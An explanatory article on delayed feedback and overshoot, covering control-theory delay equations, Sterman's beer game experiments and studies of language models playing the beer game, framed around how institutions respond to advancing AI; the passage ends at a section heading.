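# Delayed Feedback and Overshoot in Society's Response to Advancing AI

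## Stocks, delays and the arithmetic of overshoot

Delayed feedback arises when someone tries to control a quantity and their actions take effect late. Examples include heating a house, running a warehouse, managing a fishery and fighting an epidemic. People in these situations tend to react too late, and then too strongly because their first actions seem to have done nothing. System dynamics, a method that Jay Forrester founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studies such situations with computer simulations. Control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, uses equations, some short enough to solve by hand. Governments, companies and universities now face delayed feedback with artificial intelligence (AI), where capabilities accumulate while laws, safety rules and degree courses take a long time to change.

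### Stocks, flows and loops

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as the water in a bath, and its flows are the rates at which it fills and drains. If the tap delivers 10 litres a minute and the drain removes 6, the bath gains 4 litres a minute. If the tap is turned down to 7, the bath still gains 1 litre a minute, and the level falls only when the inflow drops below the outflow. Avoiding an overflow therefore requires watching the water level as well as the tap.

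Much ordinary management consists of holding a stock near a target by adjusting a flow. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987), the MIT management scholar John Sterman sets out the general form of this problem and lists examples ranging from the morning shower and the bank balance to the Federal Reserve's control of the money supply.

A feedback loop, a chain of effects that returns to its start, connects the water level to the tap. This one is a balancing loop, which counteracts a change. When the bath gets too full, the bather closes the tap and the level stops rising. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, as when interest on a debt enlarges the debt and so the next interest payment. A quantity under a steady reinforcing loop grows exponentially, doubling in a fixed period called its doubling time.

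### The response delay

A balancing loop works well if it responds quickly. In *Stability and Control of Functional Differential Equations*, Peet (2018) introduces the subject with a slow one, a shower at the end of a long pipe. The bather turns the hot tap at a speed proportional to how cold the water feels, but the water at the shower head left the tap some time ago. With four metres of pipe and water moving at half a metre a second, the bather always feels the result of a decision made eight seconds earlier.

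The response delay is the total time between a change in the world and the effect of the response to it. It has four parts: noticing, deciding, carrying out and taking effect. In the shower, nearly all of the delay is in the last part, while the water travels. In public institutions it is spread more evenly. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) models regulators, from financial supervisors to content-moderation teams, as bodies that observe aggregate statistics, deliberate and then intervene. After that, a new rule still has to change what people do. The equations contain only the total delay, so cutting a month from gathering statistics has the same effect as cutting a month from drafting a law.

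The supply line consists of actions already taken whose effects have not yet arrived. In the shower, it is the water in the pipe. Peet points out that one cannot predict what comes next from the temperature at the shower head, because that requires the temperature at every point along the pipe. Sterman gives the example of a hungry diner who forgets the meals already ordered, orders another each time the waiter passes, stops when the first plate arrives, and then faces a table full of dinners. Few people do this in restaurants, but Sterman notes that many do something close to it on an electric stove, when they turn off the ring and forget the heat still stored in it.

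Overshoot means passing a limit or target because the correction came late, whether or not the system later returns. A pot that boils over and a shower that scalds are both examples.

### Correcting a gap that does not grow

Let u be the gap between where a quantity is and where someone wants it. Suppose the person removes the gap at a rate b, a fraction of the gap per month, and that the correction rests on a reading τ months old. Then

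u'(t) = −b·u(t−τ),

where u'(t) is the speed at which the gap changes at time t. With no delay the gap shrinks smoothly to nothing for any positive b. With a delay, everything depends on the product bτ, which has a plain meaning: it is the amount of correction, as a multiple of the gap, that a person sends out before feeling the effect of any of it.

Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, sets out the possible outcomes:

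- If bτ is at most 1/e, about 0.37, the gap closes smoothly.
- If bτ lies between 1/e and π/2, about 1.57, the quantity passes its target and swings back and forth, each swing smaller than the last.
- If bτ exceeds π/2, the swings grow.

At exactly π/2, the swings neither shrink nor grow, and *Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations* (2022) gives the length of a full cycle as four times the delay. An institution with a four-month delay, responding at the strength that puts it on this boundary, would swing from one extreme to the other and back every sixteen months.

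If b is 0.5 a month, a gap of 100 produces a correction of 50 a month. With a delay of two months, bτ is 1. If the gap has been constant at 100 up to month zero, it closes after two months, but the correction continues because it is still based on readings from when the gap was open. By month four the quantity is 50 past its target. It then turns back, overshoots in the other direction by about 24 shortly before month nine, and settles through further swings, each a little under half the size of the one before.

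With a delay of four months, bτ is 2. The gap again reaches zero at month two, but the correction now continues at full strength for another two months. The quantity is 150 past its target at month six, then swings back and is 208 past it on the original side between months thirteen and fourteen. Each swing is about 38 per cent larger than the last. Outside conditions have not changed, so the correction causes all of this disturbance.

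When b = 0.5, the swings die away if the delay is under 3.14 months, and the return is smooth only if the delay is under about 22 days. Someone who cannot shorten the delay can respond more gently. With a four-month delay, any b below 0.39 makes the swings die away, but a smooth return needs b of 0.09 or less, which closes the gap slowly, at 9 per cent a month. In the shower, the same threshold applies to how fast the bather turns the tap, and Peet concludes that any bather "will get scalded if sufficiently impatient".

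The growing swings depend on the delay being a dead time, a fixed wait during which nothing happens. Delays can also be spread out, so that some of the effect arrives at once and some much later. For one common spread, the exponential distribution, Haskovec reports that a smooth return requires b times the average delay to be at most 1/4, a stricter condition than for a dead time. But with an exponential delay the swings always die away, however long the average delay. Riddalls and Bennett (2000), in *The Stability of Supply Chains*, found a similar contrast when they wrote a well-known management game as a delay equation. A statute that applies from a fixed date resembles a dead time, while firms that retrain staff one by one create a delay closer to the spread-out kind. Most real responses probably mix the two.

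Taking the supply line into account also helps. Let the supply-line weight β be the fraction of the supply line that a decision-maker counts, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Warburton, Disney and colleagues (2004), in *Further insights into "The stability of supply chains"*, worked out the longest tolerable delay for each weight. With b = 0.5 and β = 0, the limit is the 3.14 months already given. It rises to 5.4 months at β = 0.25 and 10.3 months at β = 0.4, and once β reaches 0.5 any delay is tolerable. They checked their formula against simulations and found that Riddalls and Bennett's 2002 formula understated the tolerable delay by 25 per cent on average. So a person needs to count only half of the actions under way, provided the gap does not grow by itself.

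### Correcting a gap that grows by itself

Many gaps do grow by themselves. An epidemic spreads while the health ministry prepares its measures, and researchers have measured doubling times of months for several quantities in AI. Let g be such a gap, growing at rate a, and let someone correct it at rate k on a reading τ months old:

g'(t) = a·g(t) − k·g(t−τ).

The correction has to outrun the growth, so k must exceed a. The delay must also stay below

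arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²),

a limit that Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, derive as a warm-up to a paper on the control of processes such as heat flow. Their main observation about it is that the limit shrinks as k rises, and that even for the gentlest workable k it never reaches 1/a. Beyond a delay of 1/a, then, no strength of response works. Too weak a response loses to the growth, and any response strong enough to beat the growth sends out more than the whole gap before the first of it lands. Kunisch and Rodrigues remark that the literature had not stated this fact explicitly, although it had long been clear that a given response can fail if the delay is long enough.

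Since a equals ln 2 divided by the doubling time, 1/a is about 1.44 doubling times. This is the most useful of these numbers because it can be calculated without knowing how strongly anyone responds.

Suppose the gap doubles every six months, so that a = 0.116 per month, and the response delay is four months. A gap of 100 then grows to 159 before the first action takes effect.

- With k = 0.1 the response is too weak. It slows the growth, from doubling every six months to doubling about every 28, but does not stop it.
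- With k = 0.25 it works. This response can tolerate a delay of up to 4.9 months, and the gap dies away in swings, each less than three fifths the size of the one before.
- With k = 0.4 the response is too strong. It tolerates only 3.3 months, and at four months each swing is some 40 per cent larger than the last.

The range of strengths that work narrows quickly as the delay lengthens. For the same six-month doubling time it runs as follows.

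| Response delay | Strengths that work (fraction of the gap per month) |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.12 to 0.71 |
| 4 months | 0.12 to 0.32 |
| 6 months | 0.12 to 0.19 |
| 8 months | 0.12 to 0.13 |
| 8.7 months or more | none |

With a two-month delay, a regulator could misjudge the right strength of response several-fold and still succeed, but with an eight-month delay the regulator would need luck. The regulator also has no easy way to tell whether a response is too strong or too weak, because one that is too strong looks like a success in the first months after it takes effect.

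### What relaxes the limit

All of this applies to a decision-maker who reacts only to an old reading. How much more a better-informed decision-maker can do depends on what else they know.

Counting the full supply line of actions already under way removes the upper limit on the response strength k. With a six-month doubling time and a four-month delay, any k above about 0.21 then works, including the 0.4 that failed. The delay must still be shorter than 1/a, because the count omits the growth that will occur before those actions take effect. Spreading the delay exponentially also removes the upper limit on k, but the average delay must still be shorter than 1/a.

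Kunisch and Rodrigues also remove that limit by using a forecast. Their rule takes the present state, projects it forward to when today's action will take effect, adds the effects of every action already under way, and responds to the result. In the example, a decision-maker who sees a gap of 100 responds to the 159 it will reach in four months. From month four the gap closes smoothly, at about 13 per cent a month for k = 0.25 and faster for k = 0.4. In theory this works for any delay. When a gap does not grow by itself, the forecast reduces to the full supply-line count, so the two remedies differ only in whether they project growth.

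Responding to the trend as well as the level is a cruder form of foresight. *Prescribed exponential stabilization of scalar neutral differential equations* (2024) shows, on a simple neural-network model, that a rule using both tolerates longer delays than one using only the level.

One limit of forecasts is that the forecaster must know the delay. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) notes that a designer can compensate for a known delay, but few governments know theirs to the month. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) cites an exact bound for a single rule that has to cope with every delay from zero up to some maximum. If one process grows at rate a, that maximum cannot exceed 2/a. This is twice the previous limit, or about 17 months for a quantity that doubles every six months. The bound covers linear rules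 that do not change over time, so a regulator who learns the delay along the way might do better.

Measurement is the other limit. Leong and Doyle (2016) prove in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* that the worst-case amplification from an error in what the balancer sees to an error in where the stick goes is at least e^(aτ), whatever rule the balancer follows. For a light stick with an effective length of one metre, watched near its tip, and a human reaction delay of 0.3 seconds, this factor is about 2.6. For a stick a quarter as long it is 6.5, which is why a pencil is so much harder to balance than a broom. For a gap that doubles every six months, the factor is 1.6 with a four-month delay and 4 with a one-year delay. With the one-year delay, a forecaster who reads a gap of 100 as 110 expects it to be 440 by the time the action takes effect, when the true figure would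 be 400. The error is still 10 per cent of the gap, but it has grown from 10 to 40, and no choice of response brings the worst-case factor below 4.

### What a linear model leaves out

These equations are linear, so the correction is always proportional to the gap and nothing limits how large the swings can grow. Real swings are limited, because a warehouse runs out of space and a regulator cannot restrict something further once it has banned it.

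In Itkin's model, a population divides between conformists and people who gain by breaking the rules, and an institution punishes the rule-breakers according to how many there were some time ago. Near its balance point, the model reduces to exactly the equation for a gap that does not grow, with the same limit of π/2. Beyond that limit, the full model instead settles into swings of a fixed size, which Itkin proves for every response curve in the family the paper considers. The more abruptly the institution switches from tolerance to punishment, the shorter the delay needed to cause these swings.

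Itkin then replaced the equation with a simulation of 240 interacting agents. Agents that reacted at once to any lull in enforcement were perfectly stable with no delay, but from a delay of eight steps they went into large swings in 96 per cent of runs. Agents with fixed habits never did, at any delay. Agents that learned from past punishment went into large swings in 66 per cent of runs with a delay of twenty steps, though they were unsteady even without a delay. Itkin calls the equation "a caricature, not a forecast", which seems right. It identifies a mechanism and gives a rough idea of when to expect large swings, but their size depends on features that the linear equation leaves out.

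### Starting late

The last calculation doesn't depend on how strong the response is. Suppose a quantity doubles every D months and nobody acts until it crosses some limit. If the action takes effect τ months later, the quantity will by then have reached 2^(τ/D) times the limit. This equals Leong and Doyle's lower bound on the amplification of errors, because an error in measuring an exponential process grows as fast as the process does.

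Keeping the quantity within the limit requires starting earlier. An advance trigger is a rule that starts an action when a forecast or early sign appears, before anyone observes harm. The trigger must be set lower by the same factor. The figures below assume a six-month doubling time.

| Response delay | Size when the action bites | Where the trigger must sit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times the limit | 71% of the limit |
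| 6 months | 2 times | 50% |
| 12 months | 4 times | 25% |
| 24 months | 16 times | 6% |

The four parts of the delay add up in the exponent, so their effects multiply. A three-month lag in statistics multiplies the overshoot by 1.4, however long the other parts take. Cutting the total delay by one doubling time halves the size at which the action takes effect, wherever the cut is made.

The factor is a minimum in one respect, because it is calculated as if the action stops growth as soon as it takes effect. In the earlier example, the weak response took effect at 159 and the gap kept rising. But the factor is too high if growth slows by itself, as exponential growth eventually does.

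A low trigger has costs, as the table shows. With a two-year delay, the trigger goes off at 6 per cent of the limit, when no problem is visible and opponents can fairly say so. Setting the trigger also requires an accurate estimate of the doubling time. A regulator with a one-year delay who assumes a six-month doubling time would set the trigger at a quarter of the limit. If the true doubling time is four months, the action takes effect at twice the limit. If it is twelve months, the action takes effect at half the limit, a year before it is needed. In both cases, the regulator discovers the mistake only after committing to the action.

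For AI policy, the question is how long the response delay of the institutions concerned is, counted in doubling times of whatever they are trying to limit. If it is well under 1.44, they can watch and react, within a range of strengths. If it is longer, reacting to what they see will fail at any strength, and they have to shorten the delay or act on forecasts. The equations can't settle which case applies, because τ, a and k are inputs that someone has to measure for actual laws and technologies. It is also far from obvious that "the limit" for AI is a single measurable quantity. Nor do the formulas describe how people in charge of a slow system behave, in particular whether they count what they have already set in motion. Sterman regarded that as something to find out by experiment.

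## The beer game

Sterman's experiment was a board game about delivering beer. Forrester had devised it in the late 1950s to introduce management students to system dynamics. According to *Booms, Busts, and Beer* (Sterman, 2015), tens of thousands of people have since played it, from school pupils to chief executives.

### The set-up

Four players act as the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory in one brewery's supply chain. Each week customers order beer from the retailer, who fills the order from stock and then orders more from the wholesaler. The wholesaler does the same with the distributor, and the distributor with the factory, which brews the beer. Pennies stand for cases, and orders travel up the board on slips of paper. A slip takes about two weeks to reach the supplier and the beer takes two more to come back, so a player waits at least four weeks for a delivery, or three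 at the factory. The wait is longer if the supplier has run out.

Each week, a player pays $0.50 for every case in stock and $1.00 for every case owed but not yet delivered, called backlog. The team tries to minimize its total cost, so the ideal stock is small but never negative. Every player starts with 12 cases, and 4 cases a week flow through the chain.

Customers order 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that. This increase is the only disturbance in the game. Only the retailer sees the customers' orders, one week at a time. Players may not talk to each other, but they can see their partners' stocks on the board. Each player put a dollar into a pot for the team with the lowest costs. Sterman told the players that the game would last fifty weeks but stopped it after about 36, so that nobody would run down their stock towards the end.

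Sterman collected 48 games with 192 players over four years. The players kept their own records by hand and made mistakes, so he checked every game against a computer model and threw out those with errors of more than a few cases for more than a few weeks. That left 11 games with 44 players, who were students at MIT's business school, executives on short courses and senior executives of a computer firm.

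The analysis excludes 37 of the 48 games. Sterman found that the games with the wildest swings and highest costs were slightly more likely to contain errors, so the remaining teams probably played a little better than average. This bias would tend to understate the swings and costs. The small sample is a bigger problem because it reduces precision. Four players in one chain react to each other, so the study has 11 independent teams rather than 44 independent people, which is too few to show much about whether executives play differently from students.

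### What the teams did

The average team spent $2,028. Sterman's benchmark was $204, the lowest cost a simple ordering rule could reach in simulation with the same information as the players. A better rule might cost even less, so the average team spent at least about ten times the lowest achievable cost.

| | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest weekly order (cases) | 8 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
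| Week of highest order | 5 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 20 |
| Variance of orders | 1.6 | 13 | 23 | 45 | 72 |
| Average cost | | $383 | $635 | $630 | $380 |
| Benchmark cost | | $46 | $50 | $54 | $54 |

All eleven games followed the same pattern. After the step in demand, stocks fell along the chain, starting with the retailer's, and most players built up a backlog, which averaged 35 cases at its peak. They ordered more and more. When the beer then arrived all at once, stocks rose to an average peak of 40 cases and orders collapsed. A full cycle took about 21 weeks, although customer demand had not changed since week 5.

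The bullwhip effect is the growth of swings in orders as they pass from customer to factory. Some of it is unavoidable. When demand rises, stock falls until the first larger deliveries arrive, and refilling it requires temporarily ordering more than customers are buying. In a simulated factory in Sterman's 2015 chapter, a 20 per cent rise in orders pushed production starts more than 42 per cent above their old level, even though no one made a mistake. Production then settled smoothly. Sterman argues that delays make amplification inevitable, but that repeated swings come from the people placing the orders.

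### The ordering rule

To find out what the players were doing, Sterman fitted one rule to each player's orders:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × supply line),

with the order set to zero if the sum is negative. The rule has three parts.

Expected demand is the player's forecast of what their own customer will order next. Each week, the player moves this forecast some fraction θ of the way towards the latest order received. Ordering exactly the expected demand would hold the stock where it is.

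The stock gap is the target minus the stock, where a backlog counts as negative stock. The player tries to close a fraction α of the gap each week, so α corresponds to b in the equations for a gap that does not grow.

The supply line consists of order slips in transit, beer in transit and beer the supplier still owes. When deciding how much to order, the player subtracts a fraction β of the supply line. The target includes a matching allowance, so a player with β = 1 aims for a total of stock and supply line, while a player with β = 0 aims for a level of stock alone.

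Psychologists call this kind of rule anchoring and adjustment. People start from a number they already have, here the demand they expect, and then adjust it for whatever else comes to mind. Sterman assumed only that the pressures players felt pushed their orders roughly as the formula describes, not that players worked out the formula.

### Two players, worked by hand

A hypothetical player in the factory's position serves customers directly and waits three weeks for each order. Demand rises from 4 to 8 in week 5. The player uses the current week's demand as the forecast and tries to close the whole gap at once (α = 1). An order placed in week 5 arrives in week 8.

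With β = 0, the target is the 12 cases of stock the player began with. In week 5, 4 cases arrive and 8 leave, so the stock falls to 8. The player orders 8 cases to cover demand and 4 to close the gap, 12 in all. In week 6 the stock falls to 4 and the gap is 8, so the order is 16. In week 7 the stock falls to 0 and the order is 20. By then the player has ordered the first 4 missing cases three times.

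With β = 1 the target is 20, made up of 12 cases of stock and the 8 already on the way. In week 5 the player again orders 12, because stock and supply line together come to 16, 4 short of the target. In week 6 the stock is down to 4, but 16 cases are on the way. The total is 20, which meets the target, so the player orders 8.

| Week | Stock, β = 0 | Order, β = 0 | Stock, β = 1 | Order, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
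| 5 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| 6 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 7 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 9 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 24 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 11 | 32 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 12 | 32 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 13 | 24 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 14 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 15 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 16 | 0 | 20 | 4 | 8 |

From week 5 to week 16, the player who ignores the supply line pays $82 in holding costs and the other pays $24. The first player's stock then swings again, from a backlog of 4 cases in week 17 to 40 cases on hand in week 21. The second player keeps the same total of beer in stock and on order, but more of it is now on order, so the stock ends at 4 cases instead of 12. The smaller stock would be a risk if demand jumped again, but in this game it does not.

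An α of 1 is extreme. For a player with β = 0, a three-week wait and a supplier who never runs out, the swings grow only when α is above about 0.62, which is the week-by-week counterpart of the π/2 limit. The average player in Sterman's sample had an α of 0.26. The chain therefore accounts for much of the size of the swings in the real games, because one player's excess orders are the next player's demand, and the wait grows beyond four weeks once suppliers start running out.

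### What the estimates say

The rule accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in players' orders on average, and for less than half in only 6 of the 44 cases. The mean β was 0.34. The best estimate of β was exactly zero for nine players and above 0.5 for only 11. Warburton and colleagues found that any delay becomes tolerable at a weight of 0.5. The best values in simulation were 1 for both α and β.

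Two factory players show the effect of β. In a team called Grizzly, the factory player closed about two-thirds of the gap each week and ignored the supply line. The distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20, the factory's rose from 4 to 50, and the factory ended up with 69 cases in stock. In a team called Suds, the factory player closed about a third of the gap and counted the whole supply line. Its distributor ordered more erratically, peaking at 50 cases, but the factory's orders rose by less than the distributor's.

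When Sterman simulated each game with the fitted rules, the predicted costs were right on average but accounted for only 40 per cent of the differences between players' actual costs. Two-thirds of the estimates of θ were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, mostly because incoming orders varied too little to show how a player was forecasting. The finding that most players undercounted the supply line is much firmer than the estimates for any single player.

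After each game Sterman asked the players to draw what they thought customer demand had been. Most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then fell to between 0 and 12. The players furthest from the customer drew the largest waves. Some players refused to believe the real pattern when they saw it. When asked how they could do better, many wanted better forecasts of demand. These would not have helped much, because a player who forgets the supply line will over-order even with a perfect forecast. Sterman thought that blaming demand would also stop players from learning, because they would look for the cause in the wrong place.

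These figures come from the 1987 working paper. Sterman published the study in *Management Science* in 1989, and the figures that later works quote from the article match. Sterman's 2015 chapter repeats the tenfold cost, the 71 per cent and the mean weight of 0.34. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, calculated from the article how much the variance of orders grew at each step up the chain, and their ratios of 1.77, 1.96 and 1.60 match the working paper's. The median β computed from the working paper's list of players is 0.30, the same median that Croson, Donohue and colleagues (2014) give for the article in *Order Stability in Supply Chains*. The working paper gives the amplification from customer to factory as seven and the chapter gives it as four, because the first compares the rises in orders (28 cases against 4) and the second compares the peaks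 (32 against 8).

### Did the players lack information?

The obvious objection is that Sterman's players did not know what customers would do, and a sensible person who sees demand double may well stock up in case it doubles again. Economists have listed several reasons why rational firms amplify orders. A firm may order in bulk to save on delivery, buy ahead of a price rise, inflate an order when the supplier is rationing, or revise its forecast after demand changes. The rules of the beer game exclude the first three reasons, but not the last.

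Croson and Donohue told 44 business students at the University of Minnesota that customers would order between 0 and 8 cases a week, with every number equally likely, and kept this information on the board throughout the game. They ran the game on computers, which eliminated the record errors that had made many of Sterman's games unusable, and paid each player $5 plus up to $20 depending on the team's costs. In theory, the best policy under these conditions is to pass on each order as it comes, which should eliminate the bullwhip effect.

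In Croson and Donohue's experiment, the variance of orders rose at 82 per cent of the links between players, and it grew from link to link by ratios similar to Sterman's. All 44 players gave the supply line less weight than the stock they had on hand, on average about an eighth as much. Croson and Donohue then ran an informal version with 20 logistics professionals. They dropped one team, which had done worse than all the others, because two of its members had colluded. Of the remaining 16 people, 15 underweighted the supply line. Their bullwhip was milder than the students', but many of them already knew the game, and they were not paid.

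In another 11 teams, every player could see everyone's stock on the screen. Again 42 of the 44 players underweighted the supply line, the orders they had placed but not yet received. The variance of orders fell by 52 per cent for distributors and 37 per cent for factories, but by less than 10 per cent for retailers and wholesalers. Croson and Donohue suggest that players far from the customer used the display to anticipate orders.

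A subtler version of the objection is that a player who knows the demand still does not know what the other three will do, and may hold extra beer as insurance against their mistakes. Croson and colleagues tested this in four experiments, each with 40 students. Customers ordered 4 cases every week, and everyone knew it. The number stayed on every screen, and all the players had passed a quiz on the rules. Stocks started at zero, the ideal level in this setup, so a team that ordered 4 cases every week would have had no costs.

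In the first experiment, players had no help. The median team cost was $9,151, and one factory player ordered 500 cases in a week. In the second, the organisers told everyone the best ordering rule, which included counting outstanding orders. In the third, they also replaced three of the four players with computers that followed the rule, and told the human player they had done so. The fourth was like the first, except that everyone started with 12 cases.

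| | Median α | Median β |
|---|---|---|
| No further help | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Best rule announced | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Rule announced, computer partners | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 12 cases to start with | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Every intervention reduced the swings. Announcing the rule cut the typical spread of orders (the median standard deviation) from 15.7 cases to 5.4, and the extra 12 cases cut it to 3.8 and the median cost to $1,890. Players don't seem to have understood the delay any better, since the differences in β are too small to tell from chance and none of the weights comes near 1. They seem instead to have reacted less strongly to shortages, which is the α in the rule, though the statistical evidence for that is only marginal. When Croson and colleagues simulated a drop in α from 0.47 to 0.28 with β held at 0.08, the factory's first peak in orders fell from 16 cases to 10.

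The players' comments support part of the objection. A retailer kept a few cases "just in case something happened along the line", and a factory player complained of partners whose orders jumped from 6 to 200 and back to 4. About 72 per cent of players in the first experiment departed from 4 cases, mostly upwards, before anything around them had changed. But 69 per cent still did so with computer partners, who gave them nothing to insure against. The low median β for that experiment, 0.14, describes only the players who departed from 4 cases. Nine of the 40 ordered exactly 4 every week, so there is no gap from which to estimate their β.

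Dogan and Sterman, in *When Less Leads to More*, studied 240 players in games of this type, where demand was constant and everyone knew it. Again only nine ordered 4 cases throughout, and one player ordered 40,000 in a single week. The median β was 0.16. The standard rule fitted 16 players very badly. For most of these, a version in which the player orders more whenever deliveries slow down fitted much better. This creates a reinforcing loop, because larger orders empty the supplier's stock, which slows deliveries further and leads the player to order still more. Firms that compete for a scarce product have a reason to order this way, but these players did not, since each supplier served one customer and every case would eventually arrive.

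The difficulty remains even without the supply chain. Booth Sweeney and Sterman, whose results the 2015 chapter reports, gave 225 MIT students a written description of a factory and asked them to sketch its production over time. Orders rise by 10 per cent, and production takes four weeks to follow. The description contained all the information the students needed, but only 44 per cent drew production rising above orders, which it must do for the stock to recover.

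So missing information explains some of the size of the swings, but little of why players give the supply line a low weight. But experiments on practice showed that which facts a person is looking at does matter.

### Practice

Sterman's players played the game only once. Air traffic controllers and other experts manage systems full of delays every day, so his results may describe beginners better than people in general. *Learning to Make Decisions in Dynamic Environments*, a Carnegie Mellon University study by Martin, Gonzalez and Lebiere, found that players improved with repetition. *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making* (Fu and Gonzalez, 2006) then examined what players learned.

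Twenty people each played the distributor in 20 games of 52 weeks. In each game, demand rose from 4 to 8, fell to 4 and then 2, and returned to 4. The timing of these changes varied by up to two weeks between games so that players could not memorize it. The mean cost fell from 372 in the first game to 153 in the eleventh and 91 in the twentieth.

Half the players thought aloud during those three games, and Fu and Gonzalez counted what they mentioned. References to the supply line, the beer ordered but not yet delivered, rose from 2.1 to 6.6, and forward-looking remarks rose from 0.5 to 7. References to the wholesaler's latest order fell from 17.9 to 8.

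Fu and Gonzalez repeated the experiment with 20 new players and a screen that showed only the distributor's own stock and supply line and the demand from the two links below. Costs in the first game averaged 218, about 40 per cent lower than with the full display, but the advantage had disappeared by the eleventh game. The simpler display seems to have helped people learn faster what they would have learned anyway.

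This is good evidence that the habit is not fixed, contrary to the gloomier reading of Sterman's results. But computers played the other three positions and passed demand along unchanged, so the players learned to handle a delay but not three unpredictable colleagues. Fu and Gonzalez also did not test whether the skill carried over to a different problem. Sterman's later account is close to theirs. In the 2015 chapter, he writes that people learn to allow for delays where results come back quickly and the cause is plain, as with a shower at home. In business and public policy, the person responsible may leave the job before the results appear.

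### Governments and the game

Researchers have found that people also neglect delays in simulated fisheries and product launches, and have recently had language models play the beer game. Applying the result to governments requires more care.

The beer game most closely resembles the work of public bodies in how people lose track of the supply line, the orders placed but not yet received. Sterman doubts that real managers forget their own orders. In a market, each firm knows what it has ordered, but nobody adds up everyone's orders. Property developers all see high rents, each starts a building, and together they start too many. Similarly, several ministries or countries may respond to one problem with measures that have yet to take effect, each counting only its own. Public bodies also work in a chain, in which an inspectorate may know about a harm only through what a ministry asks of it.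 Like the players, they can mistake the delayed effects of their own actions for new outside events.

Governments also have advantages that the game's players lack. Officials can talk to each other, hire modellers and take longer than a minute to decide. The experiments with an announced rule suggest that shared understanding makes a system considerably more stable, even when individual habits don't change.

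Other differences make the game a poor guide to whether society will overshoot more or less than the players do. A player orders every week, and over-ordering builds up because several orders go out before the first one arrives. A central bank or a health ministry in an epidemic can overreact in the same way, but a parliament that passes one law every few years hardly can. Players also know exactly how much stock they have and agree on the cost of being wrong, whereas in politics people often disagree about the target itself.

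Customer demand in the beer game rises once and then stays constant, so the gap does not grow by itself. Players can settle the system by counting every order they have placed but not yet received. That is not always enough when a gap doubles every few months.

The game also provides little evidence about delays in starting to act. Players respond in the same week that they see a shortage, and the game's rules impose the rest of the delay. Players don't have to prove that the shortage is real, win a vote or overcome a lobby first. The experiments measure how people behave once they have begun to act, including whether they stop ordering in time. Estimating how long public institutions take to begin requires evidence from actual laws and emergencies.

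## The beer game played by language models

Most people who play the beer game lose track of orders that are already on their way. A company or government might hope to avoid this mistake by taking advice from a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Several research groups have tested this idea by having language models play the game.

### Models against students

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave each of the four positions to a separate copy of a language model. Every week, each copy received a short text with its stock, its backlog, the latest order from its customer, and the game's costs and delays, and replied with the number of cases to order. The copies could not communicate with each other.

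For comparison, Long and colleagues used the records of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played the same game in 12 teams. They dropped one team, whose costs reached $208,920. The other eleven averaged $3,207 over 20 weeks. The table gives the average cost in dollars for models from OpenAI (GPT), Meta (Llama) and Alibaba (Qwen), with and without two kinds of help.

| Model | No help | Told current customer demand | Spending cap | Both |
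|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11,743 | | | |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,383 | 4,351 | |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,765 | 1,608 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,559 | 1,235 | 1,063 |
| Small Qwen model | 728 | 678 | 708 | 652 |

The first two are older models. Long and colleagues write that many older models cost an order of magnitude more than human teams, but the ratio in their own 20-week figures is 2.2 to 3.7. The best set-up, at $652, cost 80 per cent less than the average student team. It isn't clear which model this set-up used, because it is Qwen-3 4B in the text and Qwen2.5 3B Instruct in the list of costs.

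The students' average is also easy to beat, because a few teams had very high costs. The median team spent $1,735, and seven of the eleven teams spent less than GPT-5 mini's $2,142, which Long and colleagues count as a saving of a third on human costs. The Qwen result is stronger, since its $652 is less than the best student team spent ($695.50).

Long and colleagues also named the Beer Distribution Game in their prompt. Decades of teaching material describe the game and its trap, so a model might do well by recalling that material.

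*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, November 2026) left out the game's name. It tested the newest large models in any of these experiments: OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Customers ordered between 0 and 8 units a day at random, and every model had this information. Over 40 uneventful days, costs were 593 for a well-tuned textbook rule, 618 for Terra, 686 for Sol, 852 for Opus, 1,051 for Sonnet, and 1,284 for a rule with the average habits of Sterman's players. At every position, the models' orders varied less than customer demand, so there was no bullwhip effect.

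*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested three small models in the same month, GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash, and they did much worse in a related four-company game of 12 rounds. The variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, and at the far end of the chain it was 13 to 179 times. A textbook rule also amplified the variance in this game, though usually by less. Two of the models ordered nothing in 39 to 60 per cent of their decisions and then bought in large batches, although the game gave them no reason to batch their orders.

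### Counting the supply line

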